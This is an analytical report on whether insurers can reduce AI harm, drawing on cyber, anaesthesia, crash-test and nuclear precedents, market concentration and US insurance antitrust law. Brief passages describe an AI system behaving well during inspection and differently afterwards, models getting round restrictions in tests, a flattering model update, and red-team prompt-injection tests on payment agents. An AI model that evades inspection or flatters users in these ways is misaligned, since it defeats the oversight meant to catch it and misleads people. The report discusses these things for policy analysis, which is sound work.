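Comparing insured and uninsured companies can overstate how much insurers' requirements reduce harm, because attackers can switch targets. Michael Daum, Allianz's head of cyber claims, says that criminals are moving from large, well-protected companies to smaller ones that are easier to break into. If a gang gives up on an insured manufacturer and robs its uninsured supplier instead, insured losses fall and uninsured losses rise, but the total harm may be the same.

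British insurers' cyber payouts, by contrast, rose from £59 million in 2023 to £197 million in 2024, according to Insurance Post's *UK cyber insurance claims hit £197m in 2024*. Among small companies that Chubb insures in Europe and Britain, claims per 100 policies rose by 86% between 2024 and 2025. Neither these figures nor the German ones prove whether insurance makes companies safer or more careless. Cyber insurers have probably helped to spread a few basic safeguards, though rather late, and nobody has shown how much harm this prevented.

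### Anaesthesia

Trout and colleagues give three cases in which they believe insurers did much better. The clearest is anaesthesia in the United States. Malpractice premiums for anaesthetists rose steeply in the 1970s. In response, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project to collect insurers' confidential files on malpractice claims and find patterns in what went wrong. The society turned the findings into recommended practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted them.

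Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Premiums also fell, even though the average payment per successful claim rose.

The project reads files only after a claim closes, when a lawyer has much less reason to hide what happened. Cyber insurers' lawyers, by contrast, get involved at the start, when a damaging report could still lose the case. Insurers that want to learn from AI accidents could copy the project's approach cheaply, but they would have to wait for cases to finish, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

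Much else changed in operating theatres at the same time. During the 1980s hospitals bought pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, and capnographs, which show whether the patient is breathing out carbon dioxide. Drugs and training also improved. The society adopted national standards for monitoring patients in 1986, when the Closed Claims Project had only just begun, so the project cannot have been the main reason for them. But its evidence that better monitoring would have prevented many of the worst injuries probably sped up adoption.

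The figures also need some care. Researchers have to judge whether anaesthesia or the patient's illness caused a death, and studies from different decades judged this differently. The fall from 56% to 32% is a change in the mix of claims, so it could also have happened because patients sued more often over minor injuries. Trout and colleagues write that the project and mutual insurers are "widely regarded as a major driver" of the improvement. That opinion seems fair, but it doesn't measure the project's share of the credit.

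### Crash tests

American car insurers crash-test cars through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes the ratings. Buyers look at the ratings, so manufacturers redesign their cars to score well. Once most cars pass, regulators can raise the legal minimum without much resistance, and the Institute then makes its tests harder. According to Trout and colleagues, the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and much of the improvement came from changes that the Institute's ratings prompted.

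The federal government tightened its own rule on roof strength in 2009, the same year the Institute began rating roofs, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Trout and colleagues also say insurers contributed to a much larger drop, of 90% in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Most of that drop came before insurers founded the Institute in 1959. Better roads, seat-belt laws, campaigns against drink-driving and faster emergency care contributed to the rest.

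The Institute works by testing manufacturers' cars, not through the policies insurers sell to drivers, and a driver with a badly rated car can still buy cover. However, Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers had insurance. Car insurers may therefore have made cars much safer while making drivers slightly more careless. An AI equivalent of the Institute would be a laboratory, paid for by insurers, that published safety ratings of foundation models for deployers.

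### Inspections of nuclear plants

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, visit each site. It also accredits training programmes and collects incident reports so that plants can learn from each other's mistakes. An insurer controlled by the plants' owners gives discounts to plants that do well. Trout writes that serious safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, while each plant produces more electricity. Nuclear insurers have also kept more of the risk themselves instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests that they believe the improvement is real.

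The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also responded to Three Mile Island by tightening its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. Operators gained decades of experience with the same reactors and learned that a plant earns more when it shuts down less often. They also had a motive that had little to do with premiums, because each company knew after Three Mile Island that an accident at one badly run plant could close all the others.

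The nuclear case is also only partly about liability. The owners' insurer mainly covers damage to the plants, which the owners would otherwise pay for. An operator that neglects a pump may lose its reactor, so it has nearly the same interest as its insurer in preventing accidents. When an AI developer's mistake mostly hurts other people, the developer has less reason to welcome an inspector. The separate pool that covers nuclear liability does inspect plants, but nobody has isolated the effect of its inspections from the effects of inspections by the operators' institute and the government.

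### Why such cases may be exceptions

Before he turned to AI, Schwarcz argued more broadly against regulation by insurance. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), he and Kenneth Abraham accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but doubt that they often do. In Trout's summary, Schwarcz, Abraham and other sceptics describe insurers that failed to curb moral hazard or could not agree on standards.

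Other research that Trout cites supports them. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in 2006 that insurers of directors and officers often did nothing to seriously limit corporate misconduct. Shauhin Talesh found in 2015 that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly taught those employers to avoid lawsuits and did much less to make workplaces fairer.

Competition explains much of this. An insurer that pays for research into safer products bears the whole cost, but its competitors' claims fall too. If it inspects customers closely, it may lose them. The three successful cases fit this explanation. In each, a shared body did much of the safety work: a medical society, an institute funded by many car insurers, and an institute that all nuclear operators belong to. No competing insurer achieved these results alone through its policy terms.

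Trout answers that insurers do more to prevent harm when the law is clear about who must pay, and when they insure large companies rather than consumers and small businesses, because one inspection of a large company can prevent a large loss. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. That period also included the Depression, a world war and the growth of trade unions, so, as in the other cases, something other than insurers may have caused the decline.

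### How AI risks compare

In the successful cases, insurers had good data on what went wrong and could see whether someone had taken a precaution. A small number of organisations made the important decisions, and no criminals were adapting to each new safeguard. These four conditions distinguish the successes from cyber insurance fairly well. The table applies them to the earlier cases and to three kinds of AI risk, though the entries for AI are judgements.

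| Risk | Data on incidents | Can insurers see the precautions? | Do a few organisations control the risk? | Do criminals adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Poor for most of the market's history | Partly, by scanning | No | Yes |
| Anaesthesia | Good, from pooled claims | Yes, such as monitors | Partly, through one medical society | No |
| Car crashes | Good, from public records | Yes, in crash tests | Yes, the carmakers | No |
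| Nuclear accidents | Few accidents, but many reports of smaller incidents | Yes, on site | Yes | Rarely |
| AI agents' routine errors | Poor, but could improve quickly | Partly, by testing | Partly: many deployers, few model suppliers | Seldom |
| Criminal misuse of AI | Poor | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| AI catastrophe | Almost none | Poorly | Yes | Possibly |

Insurers' requirements seem most likely to reduce harm from routine errors. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to predict crashes of self-driving cars, which are frequent and hard to hide. They are more doubtful about chatbots that quote wrong prices and agents that place unwanted orders, because a company can correct such mistakes quietly. Trout and colleagues add that a failing agent often keeps producing plausible wrong answers, so the company itself may not notice. They also argue that companies have less reason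 to keep data secret than they do in cyber insurance, because figures on how often an agent invents facts don't help hackers or reveal anything about customers. A company that expects a lawsuit might still prefer not to share those figures.

Insurers cannot simply reuse the precautions they require for cyber insurance. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to AI underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Kenneally found no standard cyber safeguard that would have helped in 329 of them, and safeguards that would have helped only in part in the other 28. Multi-factor authentication, for example, confirms who is using an agent but does not check whether the agent's answer is correct. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this result, and public reports are not a fair sample of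 all incidents, but either bias would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

Even if AI insurers' requirements reduce harm, insurers will find it hard to prove. Trout's employer estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the number of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year. On those figures, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy. Insurers can claim little credit for any decline, because very few companies then had insurance that named AI. An insurer whose policyholders' error rate falls in future will have to show that it fell more than other companies' rates did.

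### What benchmarks leave out

In June 2026, Gallagher Re warned against using published benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, for underwriting. Underwriters may be tempted to use them because they have so few claims to learn from. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), Gallagher Re found that benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss".

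Many models now score close to the maximum on some benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet got about 98% on HumanEval, a test of programming. An underwriter comparing two applicants whose models both score 98% learns almost nothing about which is riskier. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.

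Benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task, but insurers need to know how it behaves in use. A model that answers hard chemistry questions correctly may still misread a customer's instruction and send money to the wrong account. Real users can also type anything, and no fixed set of questions or safeguards covers every possibility. Nor do benchmarks show whether many policyholders' systems would fail at the same time. Gallagher Re fears that benchmarks may make simultaneous failures more likely, because developers who aim at the same narrow tests produce models that behave alike.

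Tests of a finished product, like those Trout and colleagues recommend, avoid some of these problems, but testing each product separately does not show how many would fail together. Broader tests are not especially expensive for a large insurer. Running one collection of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, though that is more than many small firms' whole premium.

Gallagher Re was also worried about access, because insurers cannot judge a model that independent testers are not allowed to use. In April 2026 Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The problem has eased somewhat since November, when Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale with strong safeguards and kept Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, for organisations that apply for it. An insurer can now test the public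 version but would need permission to test the one that could do more damage.

### Criminals and catastrophes

Criminal misuse is the AI risk most like those that cyber insurance covers, and Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to control or price it. Ordinary care can prevent some of it. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. An insurer can ask for access controls and check that they work.

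Criminals who use a model to attack other people are much harder to deal with. If a gang has an AI model write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved, so the attack will not appear in anyone's data on AI losses. Attackers also move much too fast for an insurer that revises its requirements once a year, or even once a quarter. Gallagher Re reports that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

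Catastrophes meet one of the conditions very well. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so an insurer could afford to inspect each of them as closely as nuclear insurers inspect power stations. The other conditions are harder to meet. Nuclear inspectors know from long experience what a worn valve can lead to, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on what works beyond general ideas such as audits and red teaming. Criminals or terrorists might cause the catastrophe, and they would adapt. An AI system might also adapt by behaving well during an inspection and differently afterwards, a problem nuclear inspectors do not face with valves.

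Nuclear operators shared reports of smaller failures, so they could learn without waiting for more meltdowns. AI developers could do the same with near misses, such as a model that gets round its restrictions during a test. They are unlikely to volunteer everything, since a frank report could help a claimant or a competitor. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want the law to require reporting, audits and tests, though they admit that regulators will know little more than insurers do about which safeguards work. Trout also wants mandatory transparency, but as a way to help insurers regulate well. Both sides welcomed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Cyber insurers waited much longer for similar help. Congress did not pass a general law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure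 until 2022, ten years after the government's meeting of experts and twenty years after California's law on data breaches.

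## Where market power lies in AI insurance

Reinsurers could have pressed every cyber insurer to require multi-factor authentication, because the insurers relied on them for much of their capital. AI insurance also has several positions from which a few firms can set terms for many others.

| Position | Examples | What they influence | Published market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsurers | Munich Re | How much AI risk an insurer can take on, and on what conditions | None for AI. They receive about half of cyber premiums |
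| Specialist agencies | Armilla, AIUC, Testudo | Application questions, tests and policy terms | None |
| Writers of standard wording | Insurance Services Office, Lloyd's Market Association | Definitions and exclusions | None for AI policies |
| Brokers | Aon, Marsh, Gallagher | Which insurers a buyer approaches | None for AI |
| Owners of certification standards | AIUC, Cloud Security Alliance | What auditors check | None |
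| Foundation-model providers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Contract terms and access to usage data | Over 80% of enterprise use between them |

No regulator publishes insurers' shares of the AI market. For cyber insurance, the association of American state insurance commissioners (NAIC) collects data used to rank the 20 largest insurance groups. Trout and colleagues want the NAIC and the Council of Lloyd's to collect similar data for AI, including premiums and the number of policies. The Lloyd's data would be very important because the American cyber figures leave out foreign insurers that operate outside the state licensing system. AI figures collected the same way would miss the Lloyd's insurers behind Armilla and Testudo.

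### Whose capital is behind the policies

A typical insurer that sells $100 million of cyber cover a year passes about $50 million of the premium to reinsurers. Without reinsurance, it would have to raise more capital or sell less cover. A reinsurer that supplies ten insurers can therefore ask all ten for the same thing. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to use this position to make insurers track their AI exposure, use consistent policy wording and demand certain minimum safeguards from applicants.

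Managing general agents depend even more on other firms' capital. According to Atrium, Testudo could raise its limit to $9.25 million per policyholder because the insurers Atrium and QBE joined Apollo in backing it. InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance* reports that Chaucer leads the group backing Armilla. Several Lloyd's insurers often share a risk, and the leader negotiates terms that the others usually accept. Chaucer may therefore have more say over Armilla's policies than its share of the capital alone would give it.

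| AI policy | Designer | Known capital |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla's AI liability policy | Armilla | Chaucer (lead) and Axis |
| Testudo's generative-AI policy | Testudo | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |
| QBE's AI endorsement | QBE | QBE |
| aiSure | Munich Re | Munich Re |
| HSB's policy for small businesses | HSB | HSB, which Munich Re owns |
| AIUC's policy | AIUC | CSIS names none |

Some buyers with policies from two providers still depend on one insurer's capital. According to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, a company can combine $10 million of cyber cover from Chaucer with at least $25 million of AI cover from Armilla. The two policies come with agreed rules about which one pays, so the buyer is less likely to face a dispute between insurers. But Chaucer's capital supports both policies, so if Chaucer stopped covering AI risk, the buyer might have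 to replace both at once.

QBE likewise backs Testudo and sells its own cover. Munich Re sells aiSure and owns HSB. According to InsureYourAgent, an anonymous online guide, HSB launched its small-business policy in March 2026 through other insurers. Armilla and Testudo have no publicly named backer in common. They could still depend on the same reinsurer, but their backers don't disclose who reinsures this business. GARP (2025), a risk managers' association, mentions only "a consortium of reinsurers" even for Armilla's performance guarantee.

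New agencies can enter the market fairly easily. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million in October 2026. Hinton reports that it plans to monitor companies' AI agents, block their bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. A single claim at Testudo's limit would use up nearly all of that $10 million. Established insurers have less trouble finding capital, and more of them are entering. In September, CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy, following Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

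### Power over wording

Insurers don't have to use the Insurance Services Office's forms, and W. R. Berkley wrote its own, much broader AI exclusion. But drafting is expensive, and an insurer with unusual wording may have to pay for the first court case about it. These expenses give insurers a reason to use the standard forms, so a few words in one form can determine who pays for losses at thousands of companies.

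How much an insurer pays can depend on the clause that determines whether several mistakes count as one loss. In the example of the airline whose chatbot misleads 10,000 passengers, the policy has a $500,000 deductible and a $5 million limit. If the mistakes count as one loss of $6.5 million, the airline pays the deductible once and the insurer pays $5 million. If they count as 10,000 losses of about $650, each subject to the deductible, the insurer pays nothing.

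After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues want the Insurance Services Office and the Lloyd's Market Association to publish model clauses that define when AI losses count as one event. For example, a clause could say whether similar invented answers count as one loss if they all come from the same bad dataset.

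### What brokers and model providers know

Large brokers see many buyers' applications and many insurers' offers, which gives them influence over how others understand the market. Aon arranged OpenAI's cover of up to $300 million. Its staff helped write *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and the Geneva Association's chart of AI exclusions adapts Aon's work. *Aon and Blackstone launch Lloyd’s syndicate Cortina* (McGee, 2026) reports that Aon launched a Lloyd's insurer, Cortina, in November 2026 with money from funds that Blackstone manages. Cortina is not specifically for AI, but a broker that launches an insurer may gain by sending clients to it, even though the broker works for the buyer.

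Brokers also publish much of the market's evidence. CSIS explains insurers' retreat partly by citing a 978% rise in cumulative American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. A cumulative count cannot fall, even if fewer suits are filed each year. Testudo compiled the figures, and Gallagher Re, which helped Testudo launch its policy, reported them. Both firms benefit when businesses worry about being sued.

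Foundation-model providers have a stronger position because their customers have few alternatives. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports comparable terms at other providers. If the airline paid $200,000 a year for its model and a fault in the model cost it $6.5 million, it could recover at most $200,000. The same cap would apply to an insurer that paid the airline's claim and then sued the provider. The main exception is intellectual property claims, which the large providers promise to cover for their customers. According to CSIS, even large companies routinely accept terms from these providers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

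The providers also have the usage data that insurers want. Suppose a company buys an AI agent for customer service and its staff gradually start using it for financial advice. The provider could notice the change from summary data about the agent's answers, long before the company filled in its next insurance questionnaire. Trout and colleagues, who include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, want providers to build dashboards that would help insurers price and monitor such risks.

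If a provider shared data with only one insurer, that insurer could offer low prices to the safest customers and leave its competitors with the riskier ones. The competitors would not know why their claims were rising. A provider may also be reluctant to hand over records that suggest its own model was at fault.

### What a concentration index misses

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share of the market. It ranges from near zero, for a market with many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

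Suppose four insurers sell all the AI cover in a country, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Now suppose the three largest insurers start requiring the same safety certificate. The index is still 3,000 because no customer has changed insurer, but developers now face the same requirement across 90% of the market. A developer that cannot get the certificate can turn only to the smallest insurer, which may be unwilling to cover it or lack the capital to do so.

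If the three had merged, the index would have risen to 90² + 10² = 8,200. That figure would overstate the certificate's effect on prices, because the three insurers still compete on premiums, limits and claims handling. But it is more accurate than 3,000 for the safety requirements.

The index can also understate concentration when firms share a source of capital. Suppose the firms with 30% and 20% are both managing general agents that use the same insurer's capital. If shares are measured by source of capital, they are 40%, 50% and 10%, and the index is 4,200. If that insurer withdrew, half the market would need a new source of capital.

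Nobody can calculate the index for AI insurance without market shares. For foundation models, one published figure gives a minimum. If three providers have 80% of enterprise use, the index is lowest when they split it equally, at about 26.7% each. That gives 3 × 26.7², or roughly 2,130, before adding any other providers. The foundation model market is therefore highly concentrated by the American measure, however the three providers divide the 80%.

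### How concentrated models favour large insurers

Concentration among model providers also limits how far an insurer can spread its risk. Three providers share 80% of use, so at least one of them must have 26.7% or more. If an insurer has 1,000 policyholders who resemble the market, about 270 of them will depend on one provider. A fault in that provider's models that cost each of those policyholders $2 million would cost the insurer $540 million.

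If a $540 million loss happened once a century, the average cost would be $5.4 million a year, or $5,400 per policyholder, which many companies could afford. But the insurer has to be able to pay the full $540 million in any year. If investors wanted an extra 6% a year for putting that much money at risk, the extra return would cost the insurer about $32 million a year, six times the average loss.

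A large insurer or reinsurer can cover this risk more cheaply because the capital it keeps for hurricanes, factory fires and shipwrecks is also available for losses from a faulty AI model. These disasters are unlikely to all happen in the same year. A small insurer that covers only AI has no other kinds of risk to balance this one. It can pass the risk to a larger firm, keep its coverage limits low or exclude this kind of loss. Reliance on a few AI models therefore tends to leave few firms able to insure them.

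Kevin Kalinich of Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". For now, AI insurers mostly keep coverage limits low and exclude large failures of the underlying models. These exclusions help small insurers stay in the market, but leave policyholders to bear the losses that would hit most of them at once.

The exclusions are also hard to apply to wrong answers, because the insurer has to work out whether the foundation model or the customer's own set-up caused the mistake. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators might rerun the customer's prompts on the model alone, but this requires good logs and a provider that still offers the version that failed.

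The estimate of 270 simultaneous losses may be too high. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps most when a model stops working, and less when the model keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after users complained that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. The episode caused no known insurance disaster, but it shows how quickly one company can change the behaviour of a widely used product.

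CSIS goes further and argues that AI differs from cyber risk because a cyber breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that run the same software. Its own example of a shared failure weakens this contrast. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers at companies around the world, whether or not they used AI. American cyber insurers still paid out less than half of their premiums in claims that year. A shared failure can be serious without ruining insurers, so the size of the loss matters as well as the number of companies affected.

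### One insurer or many

Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer for catastrophes at the leading AI developers. One reason is that this insurer would have a stronger incentive to fund safety research, because no competitor would benefit from it. It would also have no need to relax its requirements to win customers, and Trout expects its standards to vary less between years when insurance is cheap and years when it is scarce.

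Trout cites a study of housing insurance in Switzerland, where some cantons have a public monopoly, as evidence that monopolists invest more in preventing losses. He also points to American Nuclear Insurers, the only seller of some compulsory nuclear cover, which permanently employs nuclear engineers. Because the Swiss monopolies are public, they are of limited use for judging a private insurer, which might keep more of its income as profit.

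Kidnap insurance suggests that a small group of insurers can achieve some of the same benefits as a monopoly. This cover could encourage kidnappers by making a large ransom more likely. According to Trout, scholars think insurers have limited this danger partly because so few of them sell the cover.

For AI catastrophes, though, a competitive insurance market may not exist. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer developers a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail well before cover reaches the $2 billion or more that he would like developers to carry, so the realistic alternative to a single insurer might be no insurer at all.

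At those prices, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If half the premium went to claims, the price would imply a full payout once every 20 to 33 years. A monopolist might charge this much because it feared a disaster, or because the developer had no other insurer to choose. Without competing quotes or a claims history, a regulator would find it hard to tell which reason explained the price. An insurer owned by the developers would have less reason to overcharge, since any surplus would go back to its owners.

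A single insurer's mistakes would also be harder to notice. The nuclear insurers' estimate of accident risk proved better than the American government's, but this comparison was possible only because both had made estimates. If a sole AI insurer wrongly decided that a precaution was useless, it could drop the requirement for every developer, and no competitor would profit from proving it wrong. Trout proposes that the law require the insurer to search systematically for new threats. The insurer might then consider more threats, but it would still decide which ones to take seriously.

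Under negligence law, a monopoly insurer may even have a reason to keep safety standards low. Courts often compare a company's precautions with those of its industry. If the insurer paid for research showing that a $1 million precaution worked, developers that had not adopted it would be easier to sue, and the insurer would have to pay the resulting claims. Trout therefore expects a monopolist to help the worst developers reach the normal standard but to have less interest in raising it. He favours strict liability partly because it weakens this incentive, since a developer owes damages whatever its competitors do.

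The insurer would also depend on very few clients. If it covered five developers that paid equal premiums, losing one would cut its revenue by 20%, so a dissatisfied developer could press it to lower its prices or ignore a problem. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial-strength rating, which is an outside agency's judgement of its ability to pay claims. An insurer that charged too little could lose the rating and therefore the right to sell this cover.

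If the law required developers to buy insurance and only one insurer sold it, that insurer could also stop a developer from operating by refusing to cover it. The refusal would have much the same effect as a government denying a licence, but the people making the decision would not be accountable to voters. CSIS raises this concern about insurers' power in general.

The case for a single insurer is much weaker for everyday mistakes such as wrong refund advice. The losses are small enough for many insurers to cover, and frequent claims soon expose bad pricing. Here, Trout and colleagues would keep competing insurers but have reinsurers and oversight bodies press all of them to require the same minimum safeguards. Insurers could still compete on price, but a developer couldn't avoid the safeguards by switching insurers.

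## How shared standards can shut out competitors, and what competition law says

When every insurer requires the same safeguard, a developer that cannot provide it may be unable to buy cover, even if its product is safe. Its competitors then gain customers even if the safeguard prevents no harm. Nearly all such standards exclude someone, but most are useful, so competition law does not ban them. Courts and regulators look at who agreed on the standard, how they chose it and how it affects the market.

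### Four ways to exclude a competitor

| What happens | Who gains | Who loses | What evidence would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers agree to withhold cover from companies without a certain safeguard | Insurers that no longer lose customers to a more lenient competitor, and developers that already comply | Other developers, and any insurer willing to cover them | Messages between insurers about refusing cover, or refusals that start together with no new claims to explain them |
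| Established developers shape the tests | Developers whose products suit the tests | Newcomers with a different design | Committee votes that follow members' commercial interests, and tests that predict few real failures |
| Only one supplier sells a required safeguard | That supplier | Developers that have to buy from it, and suppliers of alternatives | A price rise after the rule takes effect, and test results showing that other safeguards work as well |
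| One firm writes the standard, arranges the audit and sells the policy | That firm | Competing insurers and their customers | Slower audits or lower pass rates for companies that buy cover elsewhere |

None of this evidence is conclusive. Ten insurers might start refusing to cover one type of AI agent in the same month because they read about the same accident. A safeguard may have only one supplier because nobody else has made one that works. Even if the firm in the last row never favoured its own insurance customers, it would still learn a lot about other insurers' customers. If a competing insurer required the firm's certificate, the firm would test that insurer's applicants and could offer cheap cover to the safest of them.

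### Naming a filter or setting a failure rate

Suppose three start-ups each sell banks an agent that talks to customers and makes small payments. Two use a model hosted on its provider's servers, with the provider's filter against malicious instructions. The third uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and has built its own filter. Testers attack each agent 10,000 times and count the unauthorised payments.

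| Agent | Unauthorised payments | Rule A: use the model provider's own filter | Rule B: at most 10 unauthorised payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model and filter | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| Provider's model and filter, badly set up | 30 | Passes | Fails |
| Open-weight model, start-up's own filter | 4 | Fails | Passes |

Rule A rejects an agent that did as well as the best of the others and accepts the one that did worst. To get insurance, the open-weight start-up would have to rebuild its product on the provider's model, and the provider would gain a customer without making anything safer.

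An insurer could still have an honest reason for Rule A. A company that runs its own model can turn its filter off the day after the test, whereas the provider of a hosted model can keep its filter on. But the insurer could instead require logs and a new test after every important change, and the open-weight start-up could meet those requirements.

Rule B can also exclude competitors if someone chooses the attacks unfairly. A provider that helped write the test might suggest attacks it had already trained its filter to stop. The start-up could at least challenge that choice with evidence, whereas under Rule A no test result would help it.

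### When American insurers may act together

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1944 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Act applied to insurance. Congress responded a year later with the McCarran–Ferguson Act, which left most insurance regulation to the states and gave insurers a partial exemption. The Court explained the exemption's limits in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the main case on insurers that act together to change policy wording.

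Suppose ten insurers require the same safety certificate for AI agents. A lawyer would first ask whether they agreed to require it. An insurer that decides alone has not broken the ban on anticompetitive agreements, even if the other nine make the same decision.

If they did agree, the exemption would cover the agreement only if it was part of "the business of insurance". Courts ask whether the practice spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether only insurance firms take part. An agreement among insurers about policy wording will usually qualify. An agreement that includes an auditor or a model provider is less likely to, because the Act protects a type of activity, not insurance companies. In 1979, the Court refused to exempt an insurer's agreement with pharmacies on the price of prescription drugs.

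The exemption also applies only to the extent that state law regulates the activity. Insurers that sell under a state licence and file their policy wording have a good claim to it. Much AI cover comes from Lloyd's and other specialist insurers outside that system, whose claim is less certain. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Hartford Fire* whether the states regulated the reinsurers enough for the exemption to apply.

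The exemption never protects boycotts, coercion or intimidation. An agreement outside the exemption isn't necessarily illegal, because courts usually weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. In 2021 Congress removed most of the exemption for health insurers but kept it for liability insurers.

### Hartford Fire

In the early 1980s most American liability insurers used a standard policy from the Insurance Services Office, then an association of about 1,400 insurers. The policy covered injuries that happened while it was in force, even if the victim sued decades later. The Office had been revising it since 1977. Hartford Fire, a large insurer, wanted four changes:

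- The policy would cover only claims that victims made during the policy period.
- It would cover only incidents after a set date.
- It would no longer cover sudden and accidental pollution.
- The cost of defending a claim would count towards the policy limit.

Each change would have reduced what insurers paid. The Office agreed to offer a policy limited to claims made during its term, but as an alternative to the traditional one. Its committees rejected Hartford's other demands, and its board approved the new policies in December 1983.

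Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs later sued. The justices had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true because the case had not gone to trial. According to the complaints, Hartford then persuaded General Re, the largest American reinsurer, to either get the changes made or "derail" the new policies. The reinsurers' trade association told the Office that its members would not reinsure them. A broker warned the Office's board that no reinsurer would "break ranks". Hartford and three other insurers, Aetna, CIGNA and Allstate, encouraged reinsurers in London to refuse as well.

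The Office then invited reinsurers to speak to its executive committee, which it had never done before. The reinsurers demanded changes to the policies and said they would otherwise provide no reinsurance. The committee removed all pollution cover and added a set date to the policy that covered claims made during its term. After most of the states whose approval it needed had agreed, the Office stopped providing data and price calculations for its 1973 policy, which most members could not afford to use without them. A few insurers that had lost a vote thus got much of what they wanted by turning to the reinsurers, whose capital the other insurers needed.

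A district court dismissed the case in 1989 because of the exemption, but an appeals court revived it. In June 1993 the Supreme Court allowed most of the claims to continue. All nine justices agreed that American insurers did not lose the exemption simply by working with foreign reinsurers. The Court also held, by five votes to four, that American courts could hear the claims against the London reinsurers because the reinsurers could have obeyed both British and American law.

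The justices disagreed about what counts as a boycott. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of them, used the example of Captain Boycott, whose tenants were in a dispute with him over rent. If the tenants had only refused to renew their leases until he lowered the rent, they would have been bargaining together. But they also refused to sell him food, and using this unrelated transaction as leverage made it a boycott. Reinsurers that jointly refuse to reinsure a policy because of its wording are therefore not engaged in a boycott, since the wording determines what they would have to pay for. They may be engaged in one if they also refuse to reinsure the same insurer's other policies. The complaints described threats of this kind.

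The same distinction would matter for AI. Suppose the main reinsurers agreed not to reinsure liability policies for AI agents that lacked a certain certificate. Under Scalia's test, this would be an agreement on terms, which the exemption might protect. If they also refused to reinsure an insurer's hurricane policies until the insurer required the certificate, that refusal would probably be a boycott.

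Justice David Souter, writing for the other four justices, objected that reinsurers could often find a connection between the two kinds of policy. For example, they could argue that a risky line of business made an insurer more likely to go bankrupt, and that reinsuring a bankrupt insurer costs more. With AI, that argument could be correct, because one faulty model might lead hundreds of an insurer's policyholders to file claims. Souter's own reason for calling the insurers' conduct a boycott was that they had recruited outsiders to force their competitors to accept their terms.

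The justices rejected one claim against the American defendants because it alleged that insurers and the Office had jointly drafted restrictive wording for umbrella and excess policies, but did not allege any refusal to deal. Drafting a harsh exclusion together is therefore not a boycott in itself.

### What the insurers agreed to change

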